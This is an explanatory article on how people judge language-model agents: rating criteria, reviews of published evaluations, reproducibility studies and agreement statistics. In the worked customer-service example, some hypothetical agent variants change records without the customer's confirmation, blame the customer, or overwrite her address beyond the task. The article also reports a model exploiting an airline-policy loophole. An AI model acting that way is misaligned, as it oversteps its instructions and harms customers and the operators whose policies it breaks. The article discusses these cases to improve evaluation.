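# Human Judgement in the Evaluation of Language-Model Agents: Appropriateness, Relevance, Adequacy, Success and Overhead

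## What people are asked to judge about an agent

An agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools and responding to what they return. A tool call is a request from the agent to an outside program, such as a search, a database query or a click on a web page. The trajectory is the full record of one run: the agent's observations, reasoning and actions, the tools' outputs, and the final answer. Companies use agents to fix software, look things up on the web and deal with customers.

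A programmatic check can test some of an agent's work by inspecting an answer, a file or a database and returning pass or fail. It can't determine whether a reply suited an angry customer or a market survey was thorough enough, so evaluators ask people, called raters, to score the run. Raters score qualities such as appropriateness, relevance, adequacy and success. Evaluators often also log the overhead, which is the tool calls, time and money the run used.

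### One run and four questions

The four words are easiest to tell apart in an example. This one is invented, but it follows the rules of the retail tasks in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for customer-service agents.

A customer writes that the battery-powered desk lamp she received last week no longer holds a charge, and she wants to exchange it for the mains-powered version. The agent has tools for reading and changing the shop's records. Under its policy document, it must verify the customer's identity, and it must describe any change in detail and get an explicit yes before making it. Each delivered order allows only one exchange, so the agent must also list all the items the customer wants to exchange before making the exchange.

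The agent makes 14 tool calls. Two look up her account, because the first e-mail address she gives is wrong. One opens her profile, and four open past orders until the agent finds the lamp. One lists the shop's product types, three are identical look-ups of the lamp's versions, and one calculates the price difference. After she says yes, one call files the exchange, and the last re-reads the order to check it. Only the filing call changes anything. It includes the order number, the lamp being returned, the replacement lamp and the card that will be charged the difference, and the tool marks the order "exchange requested". The agent then writes that the exchange is under way and that an e-mail will explain how to return the old lamp. It sends this message 95 seconds after her first one.

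*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports that three models averaged 6.6 to 7.9 tool calls and 29 to 124 seconds per task on τ-bench's retail tasks. By comparison, the lamp exchange used many tool calls but took a typical amount of time.

Relevance is whether the response or action bears on what the customer asked. Adequacy is whether the result contains or does enough to meet her need. Appropriateness is whether the agent's conduct suits the situation, the person and the rules that apply. Success is the judgement that the task is complete, and the success rate is the share of attempted tasks judged complete. The run as described does well on all four.

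Small changes to the example show how these judgements can differ. Suppose the agent explains the exchange policy correctly, reports that the mains version is in stock, and stops. Everything it wrote is relevant, but the result is inadequate because she still has a lamp that doesn't work. Or suppose it files the right exchange without asking her to confirm, and adds that customers often ruin these batteries themselves. The result is adequate, but the agent has broken the policy and been rude. *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which an agent may answer each question correctly and still fail overall because its responses are confusing, inconsistent or inappropriate. Finally, suppose the agent handles the exchange properly but, having read that she is staying with her sister, also overwrites the default address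 on her account. The exchange succeeds, but her next order will go to the wrong address.

| Version of the run | Relevant | Adequate | Appropriate | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first described | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explains the policy, files nothing | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Files without asking, blames the customer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if only the records count |
| Files correctly, also changes her address | Yes, for the exchange | Yes | No | Depends on which records the check covers |

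### Words without standard definitions

None of the four words has a standard definition, and they came to agent evaluation from different fields. Adequacy comes from machine translation. In the early 1990s DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded a series of comparisons between translation systems. The 1992 round relied on a comprehension test and a quality panel, according to *Evaluation of Machine Translation* (White, O'Connell and Carlson, 1993). The 1993 round evaluated fluency and adequacy, which was the degree to which the machine's version contained the meaning of an expert human translation. Because the organisers knew that opinions about translations differ, they took judgements from people who were not translators and spread them over many data points, as *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* (White and O'Connell, 1994) describes.

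The lamp exchange has no expert translation to compare the output with, so a rater has to work out what the customer needed before deciding whether she got it. "Adequacy" therefore covers much more judgement than it used to. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form on which researchers record how they ran a human evaluation, includes a question about whether raters judge an output in its own right or against a frame of reference inside or outside the system. Raters can judge relevance from the request and the reply alone, but to judge adequacy and appropriateness they need an outside standard, which somebody has to supply.

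Appropriateness and relevance come from research on dialogue systems, where a reply can be grammatical and true but still not suit the conversation. That field has no settled vocabulary either. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) lists more than 27 criteria and finds that few papers used exactly the same set. It groups appropriateness and adequacy with naturalness and overall quality, as expressions of a general opinion about the text. The two words would then mean nearly the same thing, but in the third version of the lamp run a rater gives opposite answers for them.

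Researchers often use the same name for different criteria. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) reports that they had used "fluency" for 15 different criteria, and *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG* (2024) also finds that the meanings of criterion names vary considerably. (NLG is natural language generation, the production of text by machine.) Names are also used inconsistently in agent research. Cao and colleagues score "tone appropriateness", which they define as professional, non-dismissive language in all of the agent's messages, and all three of their models received perfect marks for it. An agent that filed the exchange politely without asking for confirmation would also pass that test, because the missing confirmation falls under a separate heading, policy compliance. A reader who saw only the word "appropriateness" in a results table could easily think the perfect marks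 covered more than tone.

Writing out the definition does seem to help. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024), researchers damaged texts in 18 ways and asked people which qualities each kind of damage would affect, giving them definitions of varying detail. People answered more consistently when the definitions were fuller. With the most successful type of definition, their answers matched the researchers' expectations in 94.4% of cases.

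### Forms of judgement

The simplest judgement is a yes/no verdict on whether the agent did what the user asked. These verdicts can be combined into a success rate, but an agent that found the right lamp and failed at the last tool call gets the same verdict as one that never found the customer. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, recommends partial credit for this reason.

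A scale from 1 to 5 captures finer differences. *Towards Pervasive Distributed Agentic Generative AI* (Molinari and Ciravegna, 2025) includes examples of such ratings. Franciscatto and colleagues used five-point scales for qualities such as usefulness and transparency, and Shaer and colleagues had experts and novices rate generated ideas for relevance, innovation and insightfulness. But the points on a scale have no fixed size, and one rater's 4 may be another's 3, so a careful evaluator will describe in words what each number means.

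Raters can avoid the numbers by choosing between two outputs. Guan and colleagues describe this as pairwise comparison, and mention the Bradley–Terry model as a way of turning many choices into a ranking. The model gives each agent a positive strength *s* and sets the probability that raters prefer A to B at

P(A preferred to B) = *s*<sub>A</sub> / (*s*<sub>A</sub> + *s*<sub>B</sub>).

If raters prefer A to B in three out of four comparisons, A's estimated strength is three times B's. These estimates are purely relative, so one agent will still rank above the other even if both leave the customer with a lamp that doesn't work.

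A checklist breaks the judgement into smaller questions. For a refund request, Anthropic's example asks whether the agent showed empathy, whether it explained the resolution clearly, and whether it based its response on the policy it had looked up. Someone then has to decide how the answers combine. They can carry weights and count towards a threshold, or every item can be compulsory. Cao and colleagues take the strict course. They multiply the benchmark's own verdict *U* (1 for success, 0 for failure) by six further marks, each also 1 or 0:

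*U*′ = *U* × *I*<sub>policy compliance</sub> × *I*<sub>policy faithfulness</sub> × *I*<sub>execution consistency</sub> × *I*<sub>data faithfulness</sub> × *I*<sub>intent</sub> × *I*<sub>questions answered</sub>

A single zero cancels the success, so the lamp exchange without confirmation would drop from 1 to 0, just as it would if the agent had invented a refund. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule ignores how serious a violation is, and suggest grading violations by risk.

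### What the rater sees, and who the rater is

Raters can look at the final message, at the state of the world afterwards, or at the whole trajectory. The first two are easy to confuse. In Anthropic's example, an agent writes that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. ICLR Blogposts' *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Agent Evaluation* also distinguishes output from outcome, and lists trajectory quality as an auxiliary measure beside the success rate. In the variant with the sister's address, a rater who reads only the final message sees nothing wrong, but the trajectory shows the extra change.

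Evaluators disagree about whether to grade the path an agent takes. Anthropic advises against requiring a particular sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee, and says it is often better to grade what the agent produced. Cao and colleagues object that outcome scoring gives the same mark to an agent that skipped authorisation as to one that followed every step. The two positions probably differ less than they seem to. Requiring a fixed sequence would penalise an agent for opening the customer's orders from newest to oldest, which harms nobody, whereas the rule "ask before changing anything" applies whatever path the agent takes. Raters can check that the agent followed the rule without grading the order of its steps. They can also compare what the tools returned with what the agent told the customer, which they could not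 do from a list of calls alone. However, reading 14 tool calls takes much longer than reading one closing message.

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026) counts crowdsourcing, expert annotation and user studies all as human evaluation, but the raters in each draw on different knowledge. A customer knows whether she got what she wanted, but she cannot see the tool calls and has never read the policy. An outside expert can check the policy but has to guess what she wanted. Yao and colleagues suggest having end users judge whether the agent resolved the task and domain experts judge whether it followed the rules. According to Anthropic, user feedback is also limited because few people give it, those who do tend to report severe problems, and they rarely explain what went wrong. Trained raters can score every run an evaluator gives them, but the work is slow and somewhat expensive.

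### The case for asking people

The main argument for human judgement is that many tasks have more than one good answer, and many ways to reach each. A programmatic check compares the result with what its author foresaw. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while working on a flight-booking problem from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. It failed the test as written, though its solution served the user better. A person reading that run could have noticed this, but could also have judged exploiting the loophole to be a fault.

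Some needs are known only to the user. If a customer wants the mains lamp for a room where it has to be dim but never says so, no reference answer will include that need. Many tests have no real customer to ask, because a language model plays the part. For example, the retail experiments in *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) pair a simulated user with a binary database check. A database check also misses tone, clarity and how tiresome the conversation was. Cao and colleagues point out that a success after 20 turns scores the same as a success after three.

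Yao and colleagues accept that agents in real use often require human evaluation, but they call human judgements subjective and noisy, and they built τ-bench to avoid relying on them. They write each task so that only one final state of the database is acceptable, then compare the agent's final state with it. This is fast and gives the same answer every time, but it works only where someone can rule out every other acceptable outcome in advance. That is feasible for a lamp exchange, where the customer's instructions can specify the version and the payment card, but much less feasible for a market survey.

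### Who decides what counts as success

Surveys of the field have tended to treat success as something that can be measured without human opinion. *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2023) divides evaluation into subjective methods, which rest on human judgement, and objective methods, which use metrics that evaluators can compute, compare and track over time. It classes success rate as objective, along with "human acceptance rate", even though people decide what to accept. Molinari and Ciravegna keep the same division two years later and list relevance under both headings, as something people rate and as a metric of dialogue quality. The labels seem to depend on whether a measure produces a number. But a success rate is a count of verdicts, which can be matters of opinion even if they are counted objectively.

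*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers a more workable scheme. It separates what an evaluation measures (the agent's behaviour, capabilities, reliability and safety) from how the evaluation is done, including whether the scoring is by code, by a model judge (a language model used in place of a human rater) or by people. Task completion and output quality, which includes relevance, both belong to behaviour. The scheme does not require success to be scored by code, though the paper still gives success as an example of a quantitative measure.

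Even when code scores an agent, people have usually decided beforehand what the code will accept. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer-service benchmark as having tools, a database and a policy, with a user scenario, a starting state and the expected behaviour for each task. For τ-bench, Yao and colleagues wrote the customer's instructions, then repeatedly ran an agent on them, looked for ambiguities and revised them. They ran each retail task more than 40 times. When they later examined 40 failed runs by hand, they found that 4 of the failures still came from a typo or an ambiguity in the instructions.

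The choice of what to inspect matters as much. τ-bench requires the entire final database to match, so the agent that overwrote the customer's address would fail, while a check confined to the order record would pass it. The agent that never asked for confirmation would pass both. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a full score may be necessary but not sufficient for success, giving the example of an agent that issues a return without the user's explicit consent. In Cao and colleagues' runs, between 27% and 78% of the successes that τ-bench reported, depending on the model, included at least one violation of this general kind. Anthropic's working standard for a good task is that two experts, judging independently, would reach the same verdict on it. Researchers can measure such agreement with statistics such as kappa.

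Even after every run has been judged, an evaluator has to choose how to combine the verdicts. Cao and colleagues ran each task four times. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of its retail runs. It succeeded at least once on 92% of the tasks, and all four times on 58%. A developer who can discard failed attempts may reasonably quote the 92%. A shop gets one attempt per customer, and 58% is the better guide if it wants the same request to go well every time.

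## What reviews of published evaluations found

Published research only weakly supports the common claim that evaluating agents depends heavily on human judgement. Most papers on agents report technical results such as task scores, and fewer than a third report anything about the people who use the agent. In the related field of text generation, human evaluation has become less common since 2020. Companies seem to rely on people to judge their own agents, but they publish little about it.

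### Papers about agents

Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, searched for papers published between January 2023 and April 2025 that evaluated agents. Two reviewers screened 138 papers, agreeing on 85% of them, and a third reviewer settled the rest. They kept 84, including some industry white papers. They marked each paper yes or no in four categories: technical performance, human-centred evaluation, safety and governance, and economic impact. A paper needed only one qualifying measure in a category to get a yes.

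Technical measures appeared in 83% of the papers, safety measures in 53%, and human-centred and economic measures in 30% each. Only 15% of papers had both technical and human-centred measures, so about half of the papers with human-centred measures had no technical ones. Only 5% followed an agent over time.

The human-centred evaluations were also less standardised. Among technical measures, 72% referred to a formal benchmark, but only 18% of human-centred evaluations used a validated instrument, meaning a questionnaire that researchers have tested to check that it measures what it should. One example is TrAAIT, a survey of how much clinicians trust an AI system. If these percentages are shares of the 84 papers, about 25 papers had a human-centred evaluation, and four or five of those used a validated instrument.

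The categories behind the 83% and the 30% sort measures by what they are about, so the figures are not the shares of papers that relied on machines and on people. "Technical" includes both success rate and latency (waiting time). If two shop managers read 500 lamp exchanges and decided which ones succeeded, their success rate would be a technical measure, even though it consisted entirely of human verdicts. The coding checklist includes whether "human users (or proxies)" took part, so a reviewer might also have marked that study as human-centred, but the checklist doesn't mention raters who are not users. Conversely, a paper in which a language model estimated how satisfied a customer would be also counted as human-centred, although the reviewers flagged such cases.

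The 30% could therefore overestimate or underestimate the share of papers that used human judges. It is better evidence for Jafari Meimandi and colleagues' argument that researchers seldom study trust, workload or ease of use, and that industry's claims about productivity are premature without such studies.

Their comparison of academic and industry papers is harder to use. It reports technical measures in 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry papers, but the overall figure of 83% can't be lower than both. The human-centred figures (34% and 57%, against 30% overall) have the same problem. Perhaps the percentages have different denominators, but we can't tell from them which group pays more attention to users.

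### Papers about generated text

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, a review of text-generation research, comes closer to the question because it recorded whether people had scored the output. It covers 14,171 papers from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. The researchers had three language models read each paper and answer four yes/no questions, including whether it used automatic scores, model judges or human evaluation. A fourth model checked the majority answers against the paper and corrected any it found wrong. The researchers then kept the 3,334 papers on the 30 most common text-generation tasks.

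They tested this procedure on 110 papers that people had also labelled. The final answers about human evaluation matched the human labels for 90% of papers, and those about model judges matched for 95%. Nearly all the mistakes were false positives, so the true shares may be slightly lower than reported.

About 95% of the papers used automatic scores. Many of these are text-overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words an output shares with a reference answer. The share of papers using human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. Fewer than 1% of papers used model judges before 2023, but 46% did in 2025.

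The use of text-overlap scores has declined in some areas but remains common. In machine translation, the share of papers using BLEU fell from 88.6% in 2020 to 61.8% in 2025. Such a score would be a poor fit for the lamp exchange, since an agent could repeat the wording of a reference reply without filing anything. Researchers also rarely explain what they take the scores to measure. Two annotators looked at 183 uses of automatic scores in 50 papers, and both found a statement of the quality being measured for only 21% of all uses and 12% of BLEU uses.

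The evidence on whether model judges have replaced human evaluators is mixed. In question answering, human evaluation fell steeply as model judges spread, and it dipped in dialogue and summarisation. But in a regression that controlled for year, task and conference, papers with a model judge were 1.28 times as likely to include a human evaluation as papers without one. Some replacement is still possible, because researchers who take evaluation seriously may well use both methods, while others may use a model where they would once have recruited a few raters. In the same regression, papers from 2025 were 0.86 times as likely as those from 2020 to include human evaluation (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.00), so the decline is only just distinguishable from no change. The task made a much bigger difference. Papers on translation and question answering were about half as likely as others to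 include human evaluation.

The share is probably lower than 43% for agents. The review left out code generation, mathematics and database queries because a program can check the results, and agents do a lot of that kind of work.

Researchers most often ask human evaluators about fluency (806 papers), relevance to the input (805) and factual truth (778), followed by correctness, coherence and overall quality. They most often use model judges to assess correctness, factual truth and relevance. The ten most common criteria for model judges include the absence of harmful content but not fluency. Appropriateness is in neither top ten, though it is one of the criteria most characteristic of human evaluation in dialogue research, the part of the field most like customer service.

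The review also counted how often researchers checked their model judges against people. Of the 679 papers that used a model judge, 254 (37%) reported a comparison with human ratings. The review's headline figure is under 8% because it is a share of all 3,334 papers, most of which used no model judge. Another 179 papers collected both human and model judgements without comparing them. In about three-quarters of these, the people and the model had scored at least one criterion in common, so the researchers already had the data and could have made the comparison with little extra work.

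### One name, several meanings

Counting the papers that measured relevance is informative only if they meant the same thing by it. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) examined this for text-generation research in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*. They reviewed all 578 papers from the field's specialist conference and its European predecessor between 2000 and 2019. Of these, 165 included a human evaluation, and those papers contained 478 evaluations, each of a single quality.

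The papers used 204 different names for the qualities they evaluated. Howcroft and colleagues grouped the evaluations by what they seemed to measure, regardless of name, using the definitions and the questions put to raters. This produced 71 distinct criteria. Even in the final round, each paper took 25 to 30 minutes because so much information was missing. The papers gave no definition for 279 of the 478 evaluations, no question or prompt for 311, and no name for 98.

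The grouping is a human judgement, and not a very reliable one. When the annotators independently classified the same papers, their agreement on the criterion was between 0.12 and 0.25, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was low partly because the papers were unclear and partly because an annotator could assign several criteria to a single name. The count of 71 is therefore rough, but the low agreement also supports the paper's main point, because nine specialists working from written guidelines often couldn't agree on what a published evaluation had measured.

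"Fluency" had the most meanings, but "readability" also had ten and "coherence" eight. Appropriateness needed several versions, depending on whether raters were judging the content, the wording or both. For example, raters might judge whether a text took account of the parents' emotional state, whether a generated question fitted with the other generated questions, or whether the choice of words suited the intended reader. Some researchers also used different names for the same quality, reporting "coherence" or "correctness" when they had in effect measured whether the content was appropriate.

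Neither relevance nor adequacy is among the 71 criteria. Evaluations that might go by those names fall under several other criteria. Correctness relative to the input covers whether a text preserves all the meaning of the input, which is close to what DARPA's evaluators called adequacy. Goodness relative to the input covers whether the text includes the input's important content. Usefulness for a task covers, for example, whether a description helps someone choose an area to buy a house in, and for an agent this criterion is the nearest to adequacy. If a paper reported only an "adequacy" score, the score could reasonably refer to any of these.

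Some researchers also put two criteria into one question. Howcroft and colleagues found 50 such questions, three of which combined appropriateness with how well the content reflected the input. A rater who thinks a reply is on topic but rude has no good way to answer such a question, and raters who face this problem will probably handle it differently.

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* cannot show whether this has improved since 2020. It pooled 7,418 distinct names for criteria from human evaluations and model judges, and used a language model to sort them into a standard list. That number is not comparable with the earlier 204, because it comes from far more papers and counts "relevance" and "Relevance" separately. More importantly, the model received only the names, without definitions or context. The procedure therefore assumes that papers using the same name meant the same thing, which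 the 2020 review found to be false.

The sorting's standard list also puts "adequacy" under relevance to the input, where it accounts for at least 64 of the 805 papers with human ratings. This hides a distinction, because the combined category cannot record that a reply is relevant but inadequate. Completeness, which is in some ways closer to adequacy, has its own category.

### Repeating the experiments

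Running a published evaluation again with new raters is a more demanding test of it. ReproHum, a British-funded project, organised laboratories in several countries to do this, and many of the results appeared in a series of joint exercises called ReproNLP. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest, and probably last, round.

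To repeat an evaluation, researchers need to know what the raters were asked. In the 2020 review, that information was missing for 311 of 478 evaluations, so at most 35% were repeatable from the paper alone. The real share must be lower, because repeating an evaluation also requires many other details. Belz and colleagues write that researchers still don't release enough information, even though conferences have introduced checklists.

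The original researchers can sometimes supply missing details. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) describes how they did so for a repeat of an evaluation of software for finding translation errors. ReproHum also had detailed information from the original researchers, and its organisers at first tried to resolve every remaining uncertainty before a repeat began. They eventually gave this up as infeasible and instead agreed a sensible solution with the laboratories wherever a detail was unclear, reasoning that a good experiment should be robust to small differences. In one case the original paper gave its results only as a bar chart, so the team repeating the evaluation estimated the scores by counting pixels.

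The 2025 round had eight repeats of six experiments, each covering a single criterion on a single dataset. One way to compare a repeat with the original is to check whether the same system in each pair scored higher both times. Another is to measure how far apart the scores were. For this, Belz and colleagues use the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean, expressed as a percentage and corrected for small samples. They call a value up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium and anything higher poor.

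| What raters judged | Repeats | Raters in each repeat | Pairs of systems in the original order | Variation between scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries in another language | 1 | 7 | 6 of 6 | 1.1 |
| Which paraphrase was closest in meaning | 2 | 120 | 6 of 6 both times | 4.1 |
| Readability of questions and answers on children's stories | 1 | 5 | 3 of 3 | 25.9 |
| Whether restyled sentences kept their meaning | 1 | 6 | 6 of 15 | 29.9 |
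| Overall quality of summaries | 2 | 4 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 | 33.9 |
| Whether scientific definitions were true | 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 | 58.7 |

Five of the eight repeats kept the original order completely. The other three showed large differences. In the experiment on restyled sentences, the system that originally came first, with 90 points out of 100, came last in the repeat, with 46. In the experiment on scientific definitions, the original pair of raters agreed that 16% of one system's definitions contained an error, while the new pair put the figure at 57%.

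The readability experiment shows why both measures matter. The new raters ranked the three sets of questions in the same order, but scored each between half a point and a full point lower on a five-point scale. The consistent ranking would be enough for someone choosing between systems, but not for a company that required an average above 4 before releasing its agent, because the main system scored 4.71 the first time and 3.85 the second.

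Belz and colleagues also pool 26 sets of original and repeated evaluations from 2023 to 2025. They roughly band the variation as good in 8 sets, medium in 13 and poor in 5. In one of the medium sets, *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) repeated an evaluation in which raters ranked three fact-check explanations by coverage for each of 40 claims. The results supported the original conclusions despite some variation in the numbers.

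Evaluations with more raters tended to give more consistent results when repeated, as did those that offered few possible answers. Results varied somewhat less when raters compared outputs than when they scored them one at a time, with an average variation of 16 against 23. The two least consistent evaluations both asked people to count things, such as contradicted facts, even though one of them used more than 130 raters each time. These patterns are only suggestive, because the 26 evaluations differ in many ways.

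When repeats of an evaluation disagreed with the original or with each other, Belz and colleagues gave the same task to language models to see which result they would support. The models' results supported the original for the scientific definitions and were inconclusive for the restyled sentences. Some readers may give this little weight, since models can share a mistake with one group of raters. Belz and colleagues also caution that the differing result may reflect an unusual sample of people.

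These repeats probably give a favourable picture of published human evaluation, because they include only experiments whose original researchers agreed to take part and supplied the details. On the other hand, many of the evaluations used very few raters, and larger studies of the same questions might well have given repeatable results. The evaluations also concern short texts, which are simpler to read than a trajectory with 14 tool calls, and Belz and colleagues found that evaluations that required more thought from raters tended to repeat less well.

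### Evaluations that companies do not publish

All of these reviews cover published papers, so they mostly miss the tests that companies run on their own customers' requests. Companies have little reason to publish those results. Surveys and interviews give a partial view of this testing.

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025, focusing on 86 agents that were in use or on trial. Of the 31 people who answered the question about evaluation, 74% (about 23) used human checks, 52% used model judges and 42% used rules. This is the best evidence for the common claim about human judgement, but the sample is small. Pan and colleagues say that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could choose several methods, so their answers show only that they used it.

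The human checks included more than scoring finished runs. In some, experts decided whether to approve an agent's proposed action before it was taken, such as an engineer reviewing a recommendation before carrying it out. This is partly supervision, but it also produces a verdict on each proposal, and published papers rarely report these verdicts.

Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set and relied on user feedback, monitoring and trials that compared two versions of the agent. Some had no quick way to check whether a result was right. For example, a team whose agent handled insurance approvals learned of errors through financial losses or delays for patients. All the interviewed teams that used a model judge combined it with human review. Two sent experts the cases the judge had rated with low confidence, along with a random sample of the high-confidence cases. This is more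 checking than most published papers report, although teams willing to discuss their methods may be more careful than average.

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, not all of them agents. Their methods ranged from informal "vibe checks", in which someone tries the product and forms an impression, to organised procedures. Many could collect judgements but not act on them, because a low score didn't reveal whether the fault lay in the instructions to the model, the documents it had retrieved or the model itself.

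Earlier surveys suggest why papers and companies differ. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a study at Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, in which teams spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing. They also cite interviews and a survey by Zhou and colleagues, which predate the current generation of models and involved mostly academics. Of the participants, 71% trusted manual inspection more than automatic scores, but 77% evaluated their systems mainly to report results in papers. That aim gives researchers a reason to use the same scores as earlier papers, even if they trust manual inspection more.

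## How agreement between judges is measured

Manual inspection is trustworthy only if people who inspect the same work reach similar conclusions. Reliability is the extent to which different raters, or one rater on two occasions, give the same work the same score. Validity is whether a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. Reliability is much easier to calculate because it requires only repeated ratings, not knowledge of the right answers.

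### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two raters give the same verdict. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), two groups of people classified 104 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures, and the groups agreed on 89 (85.6%).

Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Suppose two shop managers mark the same lamp exchanges pass or fail, and one passes 80% of them while the other passes 70%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the exchanges and both would fail 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, so they would agree on 62%. *Beyond kappa* sets out the same method for more than two labels, which is to multiply the two raters' shares for each label and add up the products.

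Call the observed agreement *p*<sub>o</sub> and the chance agreement *p*<sub>e</sub>. The raters' agreement beyond chance is *p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>. The most they could have achieved is 1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>, because perfect agreement is 1. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, is the first quantity divided by the second:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 at chance level, and negative if the raters agree less often than chance would predict.

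Dong and colleagues report a kappa of 0.59 for their two groups. Putting this and the 85.6% into the formula gives the chance agreement:

0.59 × (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>) = 0.856 − *p*<sub>e</sub>, so 0.41 × *p*<sub>e</sub> = 0.266, and *p*<sub>e</sub> ≈ 0.65

Chance would therefore account for agreement on about 67.5 of the 104 runs, leaving 36.5. The groups agreed on 21.5 of those, or 59%. Chance agreement was high because both groups thought most runs were genuine failures by the agent. The 104 runs included every case on which two language models had disagreed, so neither figure is an estimate for failed runs in general.

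Researchers commonly call a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate" and one between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial". These bands are only conventions, and the same raw agreement can produce kappas in different bands. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that a model judge with 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, has a kappa of about 0.48.

### When nearly every run gets the same label

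Kappa can be very low even when raters rarely disagree. Suppose the two managers judge 100 runs in each of three shops and agree on 90 each time. In every shop, each manager fails five runs that the other passes.

| Both pass | Both fail | Disagree | Chance agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 82% | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
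| 90 | 0 | 10 | 90.5% | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

As passes become more common, chance agreement rises towards the observed 90%, leaving so little room for agreement beyond chance that ten disagreements use it up. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it can arise because one outcome really is very common or because a rater tends to favour one label. Kappa alone can't show whether a shop's agent is excellent or its manager is reluctant to fail anything.

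This happens in real evaluations of agents. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label the steps in agents' trajectories as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on. Three experts checked a sample of the labels and found nearly all of them correct. The experts agreed with each other 92.6% of the time, but their average kappa was 0.067. One pair agreed on 98.8% of 415 labels but had a kappa of −0.006. They disagreed on only five labels, and with so few disagreements, kappa can be negative only if they never both marked the same label as wrong.

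*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* summarises two objections to kappa. Two raters may both choose "pass" for most runs because they correctly recognise good work, but kappa treats much of this agreement as luck. It also calculates chance agreement as if raters always guessed, which they do not.

Several alternatives change the chance term. PABAK, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, fixes it at one half when there are two labels, which gives 2*p*<sub>o</sub> − 1. Gwet's AC1 makes it small when one label dominates, and AC2 extends AC1 to ordered scales. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* found that AC1 stays very close to the observed agreement in tables like the third row above. Ríos-García and colleagues reported a PABAK of 0.853 for their experts and concluded that disagreements were rare.

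That conclusion is right, but it doesn't show that the experts could recognise a wrong label. Someone who ticked "correct" every time without reading would have agreed with them about as often. In the third shop, likewise, each manager failed five runs that the other passed. Their 90% agreement may be good enough for estimating how often the shop's agent satisfies customers. But if the shop employs the managers to catch rare failures, the kappa of −0.05 correctly indicates a problem, and the AC1 of 0.89 is misleading. An evaluator can avoid much of the argument over which statistic to use by publishing the full table of verdicts and adding more runs that are likely to have failed.

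### Scales and larger panels

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters who give every case one of several unordered labels. Fleiss' kappa extends it to three or more raters. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* generalises it further to raters who can put one case in several categories, which would suit trajectories with more than one fault. When one label dominates, all of these can be low even if the raters agree on most cases.

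On a five-point scale, ordinary kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as just as serious a disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha allows for the distance. It compares the average disagreement between ratings of the same run, *D*<sub>o</sub>, with the average disagreement between any two ratings in the data, *D*<sub>e</sub>:

α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> / *D*<sub>e</sub>

The evaluator chooses how to measure disagreement. For unordered labels, it is 0 if two ratings match and 1 if they don't. For numerical scores, it is usually the squared difference. Suppose two managers give four runs the scores 4 and 5, 2 and 2, 5 and 4, and 3 and 3. If the scores are treated as unordered labels, the managers disagree on half the runs, while 86% of all possible pairs of the eight scores differ, so alpha is 0.42. With squared differences, *D*<sub>o</sub> is 0.5, *D*<sub>e</sub> is 2.86 and alpha is 0.83.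 Because alpha depends on this choice, a paper that reports it should also state which measure of disagreement it used.

Alpha works with any number of raters and allows for missing ratings, which helps when 20 people each score a different selection of runs. It can still be misleading when most ratings fall in one category, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also reports raw agreement and pairwise kappa.

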